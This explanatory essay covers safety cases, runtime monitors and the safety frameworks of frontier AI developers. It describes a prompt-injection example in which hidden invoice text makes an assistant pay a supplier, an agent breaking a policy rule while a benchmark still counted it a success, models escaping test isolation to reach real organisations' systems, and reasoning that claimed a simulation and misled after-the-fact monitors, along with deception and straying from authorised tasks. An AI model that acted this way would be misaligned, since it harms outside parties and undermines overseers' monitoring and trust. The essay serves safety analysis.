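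The system checks authority when the action takes place, so withdrawing one person's authority also withdraws it from every agent further down the delegation chain. If the finance manager leaves and the company closes their account, the payments they had delegated stop. The company usually wants this, but one of those payments could be the insurance premium, so the company should transfer the finance manager's responsibilities before it closes the account.

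Besanson argues that with these records, nobody can be held responsible for an action if they did not authorise the chain that produced it. That doesn't protect someone who authorised the chain but not the action. Suppose an invoice contains hidden text that tells the assistant to pay Birch £900, and the assistant obeys. Birch is an approved supplier, the amount is within everyone's limits, and the record shows the finance manager, who authorised the chain, at its head. The finance manager never asked for that payment, but the log could make them a moral crumple zone.

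Besanson proposes labelling outside information with its source, and blocking or escalating high-stakes actions that rely on untrusted sources. If the log kept those labels, a reader could see that the instruction came from the invoice. An attacker who influences how many agents a task passes through could lengthen the chain until it becomes hard to follow, which Besanson acknowledges is an unsolved problem. The purchasing simulation had only one agent, so it did not test any of these rules for delegation.

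### Appeals and the decision to restart

An owner can also be wrong, so people need a way to challenge the owner's decisions. In UK military aviation, a duty holder who seriously disagrees with a commander can take the matter to the Chief of Joint Operations, and either of them can refer it to the Chief of the Defence Staff. Conflicts between rules need a similar route when agents are involved. Besanson would settle them in advance or send them to a person, because nobody could audit an answer that agents negotiated between themselves.

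Outsiders have less access to such routes. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) argues that people harmed by an automated decision should be able to learn the reason, complain, get a correction and, where necessary, receive compensation. Ahn also proposes a protocol for stopping AI agents that try to act outside limits set in advance. It combines an independently governed monitor, a gate that every action must pass, a safe state and a protected log, and it requires an accountable person to authorise recovery.

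Ahn has not implemented the protocol and reports no experimental data. The protocol's individual parts are familiar from runtime assurance, as Ahn acknowledges. Tests still need to show whether the people in it would do their jobs, specifically whether the person who authorises a recovery would refuse when the evidence was weak, and whether complaints would lead to corrections.

On a small scale, the company could let a supplier whose payment the gate has blocked complain to a director, since the finance manager wrote the cap and may be reluctant to admit that it is badly drafted. After a suspension, the outside accountant could confirm that the company had met its restart criteria before the finance manager switched payments back on. The directors could test this check by occasionally giving the accountant a restart request with one criterion unmet and seeing whether the accountant refuses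 it.

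## How does a safety case argue that a constraint is enforced, and stay true in operation?

The accountant can refuse a weak restart request only if someone has written down why the cap should hold. The company already has a gate, a log, a recovery plan and an owner. A safety case combines them into one argument that someone who did not build the system can check step by step.

### The argument for the payment cap

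The tree below lists, for each claim, the evidence and one defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt the claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

- The cap is enforced: no recipient gets more than £1,000 from the assistant in a calendar day, and if the gate fails, the company notices and stops further payments.
  - Context: all accounts in one name count as one recipient, and the argument covers only the current versions of the gate, the rule and the recipient list.
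  - Claim 1: The cap is adequate, because the company can afford to lose £1,000 a day to one recipient.
    - Evidence: the hazard analysis and the finance manager's figures for the company's reserves.
    - Defeater: a fraudster who bills £900 a day for 30 days takes £27,000 without breaking the cap.
  - Claim 2: Every payment passes the gate.
    - Evidence: a check of who holds the bank credentials, and regular comparisons of the bank's list with the gate's log.
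    - Defeater: the assistant could fill in a supplier's direct-debit form, after which the supplier collects money without any payment request.
  - Claim 3: The gate is correct.
    - Evidence: a proof of the arithmetic, and tests with payments just below, at and above the limit.
    - Defeater: two payments to one supplier could arrive together, and the gate could check both before adding either to the total.
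  - Claim 4: The records reveal any violation.
    - Evidence: the gate writes an entry before each payment, and the audit query finds violations that the company has planted in a copy of the log.
    - Defeater: the audit query uses the same recipient list as the gate, so it repeats the gate's mistakes.
  - Claim 5: Recovery works in time.
    - Evidence: nightly drills that time how long it takes to suspend the gate's access to a test account.
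    - Defeater: payments already waiting at the bank might still go out after the suspension.
  - Claim 6: The owner can act.
    - Evidence: the finance manager's written authority, a named deputy and records of practice suspensions.
    - Defeater: the manager and the deputy could be on leave in the same week.

Claims 1 to 3 concern preventing harm, and claims 4 to 6 concern what happens if prevention fails. The top claim depends on all six. Even if each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6%.

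### Answering defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates for autonomous systems, funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A signed direct-debit form would rebut claim 2. The shared recipient list undercuts claim 4. The records may well reveal every violation, but the company's test doesn't establish that they do.

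The company can answer a defeater by changing the system, collecting more evidence or narrowing the claim. The defeater to claim 3 requires a change to the system. Suppose the assistant proposes two payments of £600 to Northgate at once. If the gate reads the day's total as £0 both times, it allows both, and Northgate receives £1,200. To prevent this, the gate can lock a recipient's counter until it has finished with the first payment. The company then adds a claim to the tree that the lock works, and might support it with a test of thousands of pairs of simultaneous payments.

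Correcting the gate's arithmetic would not fix claim 1, because the cap itself allows the loss. The company could add a monthly limit, or keep the cap and claim only that it limits losses on any one day. That claim is weaker but true, and the finance manager can see from it that slow fraud needs a different control.

### The monitor template and its three guards

Bloomfield and colleagues' monitor template covers a machine-learning component, such as a camera that recognises objects, the guards that monitor it, and a recovery function that takes over. It has a claim for each part, plus a side claim that the parts work in combination. The side claim is easy to forget, but parts that each work can still fail in combination. For example, the gate could raise an alarm correctly and the finance manager could be ready to act, yet the alarm could go to an inbox the manager never opens.

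The template has three kinds of guard:

- An environment guard checks whether conditions are ones the component can handle. A drone might use a simple light sensor to tell that it is too dark to fly.
- A health guard checks the component itself. One method makes small random changes to the most important parts of an input and counts how often the output stays the same.
- A behaviour guard checks that values stay within permitted ranges, such as a maximum speed.

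For the assistant, the cap's gate is a behaviour guard and the language detector described earlier is an environment guard. A health guard for the personal-data judge could run the judge on 20 slightly reworded versions of each draft email. If the verdict changes for six of them, the judge's confidence is 70% and a person should read the draft. This guard can't replace the language detector, because a judge that can't handle Polish may give the same wrong verdict on every version.

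Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards because guards need more assurance than the component they watch. The data rule can't follow this advice because recognising personal data requires a machine-learning judge. They list as a defeater the possibility that nobody can fully verify an AI guard, and suggest arguing that the guard is reliable instead of correct. The safety case for the data rule should therefore claim a miss rate measured on a sample large enough to support it.

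Other defeaters on their list include guards that respond too slowly, guards so strict that they make the wider system unsafe, and guards that share a cause of failure with the component. They consider how people take ownership when a guard fails to be important, but leave it out of scope.

### How existing methods treat the four conditions

Several other methods offer ready-made arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides templates for AI systems that keep changing. One is the envelope-constrained claim, that a system is safe while it stays within tested limits and moves to a safe state when it leaves them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach, meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded, that considers safety alongside issues such as privacy.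 UL 4600 is an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products.

| Method | Detection | Records | Recovery | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACE 1.1 (Hawkins and colleagues) | Recognising the edge of the operating domain | Evidence from before deployment | A minimum risk strategy outside the domain | Leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance |
| Monitor template (Bloomfield and colleagues) | Three kinds of guard | Design, test and trial results | Override, degrade, halt or abort | Out of scope |
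| AI templates (Lee and colleagues) | Noticing behaviour outside tested limits | Logs, drift reports and approvals, linked to versions | Halt, degrade or hand over to a person | Release approvals, with roles for developers, regulators and auditors |
| BIG argument (Habli and colleagues) | Left to more detailed arguments | Left to more detailed arguments | Left to more detailed arguments | Accountability across social and technical parts |
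| UL 4600 | Indicators tied to claims | Measurements throughout the system's life | Responses to faults and to leaving the domain | Independent assessment |

These methods are weakest on ownership. An independent assessor or a release approval is useful, but neither provides a named person who can stop the system outside working hours. A company that follows one of these methods should add a claim like claim 6.

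The methods also differ in how much they cover after deployment. The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but Hawkins and colleagues cover only work done before deployment and leave safety management during operation to other processes. They also assume that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. This scope is reasonable for guidance on development, but someone still has to define the term and manage safety during operation. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies related to AI safety cases and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring and management action after deployment.

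### One prohibition on two systems

A claim also has to name the system it is about. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) shows why. Huang extracted 20 rules from a telephone company's policy and checked all 456 recorded runs of its customer-service agent against them. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

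One rule forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after a record has shown that the line's contract has ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. The benchmark still counted 22 of those 30 runs as successes, because it checked the result, not how the agent reached it. In one of those 22, the agent read that a contract had ended in January, restored the line anyway, then passed the customer to a human colleague, which was all the benchmark required.

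Huang then replayed the recorded attempts through a gate, which rejected all 30. With this gate, the prohibition holds in every run, provided that every attempt to restore a line goes through the gate, the gate stores what the records have shown, and nothing changes between its check and the action. The two simultaneous £600 payments break the last condition.

Huang's ledger of evidence therefore lists the same rule twice, as unmet for the agent without the gate and as established for the agent with it. Huang never ran an agent with the gate switched on, so the ledger contains no evidence about how the gated agent would treat the other 19 rules. For example, after the gate refuses to restore a line, the agent might tell the customer that the line is working. The gate also relies on the records, so if a contract has ended but its record is out of date, the gate lets the agent restore the line.

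The ledger lists each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. A requirement counts as "addressed" if some available method could check it. The company could sort its own claims the same way, with separate entries for the assistant with and without the gate.

### Keeping the case current

In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers keep updating while a system is in use. Developers repeatedly identify uncertainties in the safety argument, monitor them, analyse the results and respond.

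UL 4600 puts this into practice with safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that crossing the threshold counts as a violation of the claim. This distinguishes an SPI from an ordinary performance figure, such as the number of invoices the assistant processes in a day. A lagging SPI counts harm or failures that have already happened, and a leading SPI gives earlier warning.

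A good way to choose SPIs, which Herd and Heinemann credit to Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, is to ask what could prove each claim wrong in operation and then watch for it. The company could start with the defeaters in its claim tree:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cap is adequate | Total paid to one new supplier in 30 days | £5,000 | Hold that supplier's payments for review |
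| 2. Every payment passes the gate | Payments on the bank's list but not in the log | Any | Suspend the assistant's payments |
| 3. Gate is correct | Test payments over the cap that the gate allows | Any | Suspend the assistant's payments |
| 4. Records reveal violations | Recipients that the accountant's separate list identifies differently | Any | Recheck past payments to those recipients |
| 5. Recovery works in time | Suspension drills that take over a minute | Two in ten | Hold unusual payments instead of paying first and reviewing later |
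| 6. Owner can act | Hours with neither manager nor deputy available | Any | Let the assistant prepare payments but not make them |

### Why a quiet indicator doesn't prove its claim

If no SPI crosses its threshold for a year, the company has some reason for confidence, but often less than it seems, partly because a year may provide too little evidence. If the gate receives 50 over-cap proposals in a year and blocks them all, a true failure rate as high as 5.8% is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence. To support the earlier target of one failure in 1,000 from operation alone, the gate would have to block about 3,000 such proposals in a row, which would take 60 years at that rate. Planted test payments can supply the evidence much sooner, if they resemble the real ones.

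Repeated runs of the same task can provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. In Huang's data, the agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message in 456 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper limit on its violation rate would be 0.66%. But the agent attempted each of 114 tasks four times, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Treating the 114 tasks as the sample raises the limit to 2.6%.

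An indicator can also measure the wrong thing. Another of Huang's rules requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling extra data. The agent obeyed it in all 181 runs where it applied, but in one of them it checked twice, told the customer there was plenty of data left, and then sold more. Complaints would also be a poor indicator for the cap, because a supplier who receives £1,100 for genuine invoices has no reason to complain.

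An acceptable average can hide a high failure rate in one situation. Suppose 1,000 emails contain personal data, 900 in English and 100 in Polish. If the judge misses 1% of the English emails and 30% of the Polish ones, it misses 39 in total, or 3.9%, so an SPI with a 5% threshold does not trigger. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) addresses this by dividing the operating domain into situations, such as rain or no rain by day or by night, and keeping a separate estimate for each. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each observation among the estimates by probability, so if rain is 70% likely, 70% of the observation counts towards the estimate for rain. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure.

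The method reveals gaps only for the conditions that somebody chose to divide situations by. Each added condition also leaves less evidence per situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, many of which might never occur in the data.

Finally, the monitor may have stopped working. Herd and Heinemann describe a proposal by Ratiu and colleagues for "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. For claim 2, the company could count how many of the scheduled comparisons with the bank's list took place, because a report of no missing payments is not evidence if no comparisons were made.

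### Updating confidence from operation

An SPI that has crossed its threshold counts against its claim, but the simple version gives no credit for good results and no partial penalty for mixed ones. Herd and Heinemann propose a numerical alternative. They give each claim three numbers that add up to one: belief that it is true, belief that it is false (disbelief), and uncertainty. From r successes and s failures, these are

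belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 represents initial ignorance, which matters less as evidence accumulates.

For claim 5, the company ran 38 suspension drills before launch, and all finished within a minute. Over the next ten nights, nine drills finished in time and one was slow. The method first combines the old and new evidence, which here is the same as adding the counts to get 47 successes and one failure. It then applies a penalty, moving belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from the latest window. In the simplest version, a disbelief of 0.083 moves 8.3% of the belief.

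| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 0.950 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Ten new drills on their own | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Combined | 0.940 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| After the penalty | 0.862 | 0.098 | 0.040 |

The penalty makes the slow drill reduce belief by almost nine points instead of one. The company would then need nine more windows without a slow drill, or 90 nights, to get back to 0.95. If all ten drills had succeeded, belief would have risen to 0.96. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that this imbalance departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, but they chose it because they want violations to trigger action quickly and good results to build confidence slowly.

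They demonstrated the method on software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. Belief fell when the detector missed cones and recovered slowly afterwards, as intended. But the monitor counted missed cones by comparing the detector's output with the simulator's record of where the cones were. A car on a real road has no such record, so its monitor would need another way to count misses.

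It is also unclear what a belief of 0.862 means, because nobody has shown that claims with this score turn out to be true 86% of the time. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they could give implausible results. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. The scores are therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

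Some claims shouldn't have a score. If one payment appears on the bank's list but not in the log, claim 2 is false, no matter how many earlier payments matched.

### When a claim falls

The immediate response should follow automatically from the table. Herd and Heinemann suggest waiting until a drop in confidence has lasted a set number of observations, so that a system doesn't keep switching back and forth. This makes sense for slow drills, but it would be reckless to wait for a second payment to bypass the gate before responding.

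The finance manager then marks every claim above the failed claim as unsupported. Since the cap's top claim depends on all six, the company can no longer say the cap is enforced, even if it has good reasons to continue with a restriction in place. It must also look for other claims that rest on the same evidence. For example, a mistake in the recipient list weakens claims 3 and 4.

To restore the argument, the company has to repair the system, find better evidence or narrow the claim. The most tempting option is to raise the threshold until the alarm stops instead. Sometimes the old threshold was wrong, so the company should allow the change, but only with a written reason and approval from someone other than the person whose indicator failed.

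A change to the system can also invalidate a claim without triggering an alarm. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI application often depends on a model that an outside supplier can update without notice. With an explicit tree, the company can see what an update affects. The cap's gate doesn't use the model, so most of its evidence still holds. The evidence for the data rule's judge concerns the old model, so the company has to test the new one before relying on it.

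For such updates, Lee and colleagues' template requires a change procedure, SPIs within their limits, an audit trail, and no statistically significant loss of safety compared with the previous version. The last requirement is too weak on its own. If a company tests each version on 100 emails and the miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the difference usually won't be significant. A better requirement would set the largest acceptable increase in the miss rate before testing, and call for enough test emails to rule out anything larger.

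### Does writing a safety case make a system safer?

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, whose work underlies STPA, criticized safety cases, arguing that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Many of the people involved in the Nimrod's safety case started out believing the aircraft was already safe, which fits her description.

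Lee and colleagues' case study shows how a tidy structure can make thin evidence look convincing. They argue that evaluating government tenders with one human reviewer and one AI reviewer is at least as safe, fair and reliable as using two humans. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human and the AI gave inconsistent assessments 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans, a difference of less than half a tender. Agreement also doesn't show that a score is right, because two reviewers can share a mistake. Someone looking for reasons to reject the claim would probably have raised both points early.

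Defeaters are the main reply to Leveson, since they make the search for faults part of the method. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops where officials and outside experts looked for defeaters in the group's templates. This helps if the participants have the knowledge and freedom to find serious ones. But a team under pressure to launch can write down a few easy defeaters, answer them all and feel more confident. The company could check its safety-case reviewers as it checks its email reviewer, by planting a flaw in the case and seeing whether anyone finds it.

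It is harder to establish whether safety cases reduce accidents. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The industry changed its equipment, management and regulator in the same period, so we can't tell how much the safety cases contributed to any later improvement. In 2017 Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources for NASA and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They found seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases, and set out the evidence for and against each. A survey like this can explain how safety cases might help, but it can't measure their effect on accident rates.

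That effect is hard to measure because major accidents are rare. Suppose 200 installations operate for 20 years, with one major accident per 1,000 installation-years. Without safety cases, we would expect four accidents. If safety cases halved the risk, we would expect two, but even without them there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing two or fewer. The lack of accident data is therefore weak evidence against safety cases, but it is a reason to ask for evidence about more frequent events, such as how many serious faults a safety case reveals before launch.

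Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, notes that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If they draw it too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. Definitions of harm also vary. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems studied in agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they reason.

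If the assistant writes a script that keeps running after its task ends, or persuades a supplier's agent to act on its behalf, it isn't obvious whether the script or the other agent belongs inside the boundary. A more capable agent could create many more unclear cases like these, including some that the safety case's writer didn't anticipate.

One reply is to make narrower claims. A safety case covers deployment only in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and its writer can choose a context small enough to describe. The argument for the cap needs only a boundary around one bank account, not a theory of agents, because whatever the assistant creates, money can leave that account only by routes the company can list. This reply works less well for the data rule, because information can leave in many more ways than money can, and it doesn't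 work at all for a claim that an agent will do no serious harm of any kind.

Developers can also attempt the broader claims and see where they fail. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes an analysis of the risk that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the people using it. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report covering nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. It also revealed practical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, which supports the engineers' view that a method improves through use. But the usual three-part argument, which covers what a model can do, whether it is aligned and whether controls would stop it, proved inadequate. That result is closer to what Long would predict.

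## Do frontier AI developers' safety rules meet these conditions?

Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4 was an argument about one model. A company's safety framework is the document that sets out how it will handle the most serious risks from its models, including whether it may release a model when such an argument is weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. The constraints in these frameworks bind the company rather than the model, but they can fail in the same ways as the assistant's cap.

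### One release rule at three companies

All three frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe what a model could help somebody do, such as make a biological weapon. Each requires, in some form, that a model past a threshold have adequate safeguards before the public can use it.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections against chemical and biological weapons called ASL-3, which includes filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms,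 summarises the framework's release rule as requiring an internal body to approve a safety case.

The Trust in the table is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who elect some of its directors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative words | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | No deployment "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" | No broad deployment until "a designated internal governance body" approves (ConductAtlas's summary) |
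| What could detect a breach | Evaluations of the model, reports from staff, a roughly yearly outside review of procedure | Evaluations of the model, the Safety Advisory Group's review of safeguards | Early-warning evaluations, the governance body's review |
| Records, and who sees them | A Risk Report every three to six months: in full for the Board, the Trust and at least 200 staff, redacted for the public | Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, for the Safety Advisory Group | The safety case, for the governance body |
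| What follows | An investigation and "appropriate and proportional corrective action"; the Board hears of serious confirmed breaches | Release waits for further evaluation or stronger safeguards | Release waits for approval |
| Who answers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership", on the group's advice | The governance body |

This kind of rule is easy to enforce in theory, because the company controls the release. But "sufficiently minimized" has no numerical threshold, so if OpenAI's leaders accept safeguards that their advisers consider too weak, the records will show that they disagreed, without showing that anyone broke the rule.

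Anthropic's policy used to be more specific. It listed the controls that each future level of capability would require, but the company has dropped such lists and now considers them "overly rigid". Its threshold for AI that automates research shows how hard it can be to write a precise rule. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in part because AI is doing the research. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81. To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

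Anthropic's arrangements for records are the most detailed of the three. At least 200 employees can read the whole text of a Risk Report and could notice a false statement. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. However, the outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic also promises to keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", so it can weaken a safeguard without breaking the rule if it reports the change later. It does say it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from raising the risk significantly. Under a similar rule for the payment cap, the finance manager could exceed £1,000 and disclose it in the next quarterly report.

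The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to the duty holders of military aviation. This designated member of staff approves decisions about models and checks whether the policy has enough resources. But the same person also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives some of the reports of violations. The chief executive, who shares the final decision, has strong commercial reasons to release models. As an added safeguard, the Board and the Trust must both approve a decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous.

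OpenAI defines its "Leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and lets the board reverse their decisions. With Google DeepMind's internal body, as with the committees in the Nimrod case, it can be hard to say which member should have objected. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement overall, but calls its governance section "thin" and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

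### A limit that its author can move

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained a much stronger constraint. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

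The current version commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the model is safe, and Anthropic has to match their precautions. Neither applies if several companies are at a similar stage and one of them is careless, which seems at least as likely.

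Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. This is a serious argument about total risk, but the constraint then depends on facts about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly.

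A company can also resolve a breach by changing the rule. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) still lists four ways in which it fell short of the first version, and in two of these cases it then loosened the requirement. After finishing one set of evaluations three days late, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In one domain, its evaluations were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required, and the next version no longer required a specific margin. The written reasons for both changes were plausible, since rushing can make evaluations worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. The company also volunteered the list, which counts in favour of its records. Still, Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, so anyone who relies on a particular rule has to check that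 it is still in the current version.

A release rule doesn't protect anyone from a model that the company is still testing, and some of the most serious incidents in 2026 involved such models. Anthropic's policy covers internal use mainly after the fact. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

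### The rule that tests stay isolated

To test whether a model can attack computer systems, developers give it a fictional target. They switch off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to see what the model could do without them. The test is therefore safe only if the model cannot reach any real system.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that this constraint had failed. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests in environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In total, the incidents involved four models and seven runs.

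The safety argument assumed that the test machines had no internet connection. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open. Each prompt falsely told the model that it had no internet access. This statement described the environment but did not forbid anything.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest known incident takes place |
| April | The first of the other three incidents takes place |
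| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to search its old test records and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it has trouble reaching |
| 30 July | It publishes its account |
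| August | It finds the January incident while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator |

Detection was the weakest of the four conditions. Some incidents went unnoticed for about three months and another for about seven, and Anthropic began to look only because a competitor had disclosed a similar problem. The two organisations it reached had not noticed either. There was time to intervene, because the runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But one incident affected 15 outside systems within about an hour, so a nightly review of the records would have been too late for those systems.

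The records were much better. Anthropic had transcripts of each model's actions and written reasoning, and within a day it found three incidents among 141,006 runs, but that search missed a group of runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

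This result deserves some caution, because a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that examine transcripts afterwards and found they would have missed the most serious incident. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor. The monitors that block actions during a test reliably caught the behaviour.

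The same written reasoning misled Anthropic at first. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been told that everything was a simulation and said they believed it. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. It mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now concludes that the models interpreted evidence in favour of continuing and were reckless in pursuit of their task. It says it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements. If Anthropic had kept its first diagnosis, closing the connection would have seemed like a complete fix.

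In its July account, Anthropic doesn't name anyone responsible for confirming that the connection was closed. Neither company checked, though either could have, much as three organisations let an open hazard pass in the Nimrod's safety case. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence. It stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until new measures were in place:

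- A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Testers verify the isolation before every evaluation instead of assuming it.
- Prompts state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot solve it may look for a way round the limits.

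These changes are good repairs for this failure because people now verify an assumption that had gone unchecked, and there is a further safeguard if it proves wrong. But Anthropic tested the new monitors on incidents it already knew about, which is weaker evidence that they would catch a different one. Isolation also wouldn't have prevented an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions.

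OpenAI has tightened the same constraint. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it also introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems. OpenAI set out its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models offline and stops the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For research work, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. Unlike "sufficiently minimized", 35 seconds is a limit that an outsider could test. The limit starts at the order, so it excludes the time needed to detect the problem and decide to stop.

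### Decisions to hold a model back

Frontier developers stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. Some of these decisions applied an existing rule, while others depended on company leaders' judgment at the time.

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model is the clearest case of a prior rule. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches the Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. Later that month, it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model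 OpenAI had classified as Critical.

OpenAI had published the threshold 16 months earlier and applied it to an important product, which is evidence that a rule a company sets for itself can constrain it. But the Hugging Face breach had come to light only weeks before, so we can't tell whether the threshold would have been enough on its own. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A company that rewrites a limit just as it reaches it may be repairing an outdated rule or making it easier to meet, and outsiders can tell which only by comparing the old and new texts.

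It is less clear whether OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had abandoned a release planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The framework's published thresholds concern what a model is capable of, and they don't set a pass mark for honesty. OpenAI may have fixed its standard before it saw the test results, or it may have decided afterwards that they were too bad. It would have had reason to withhold the model either way, but it was enforcing a prior rule only if it had fixed the standard beforehand.

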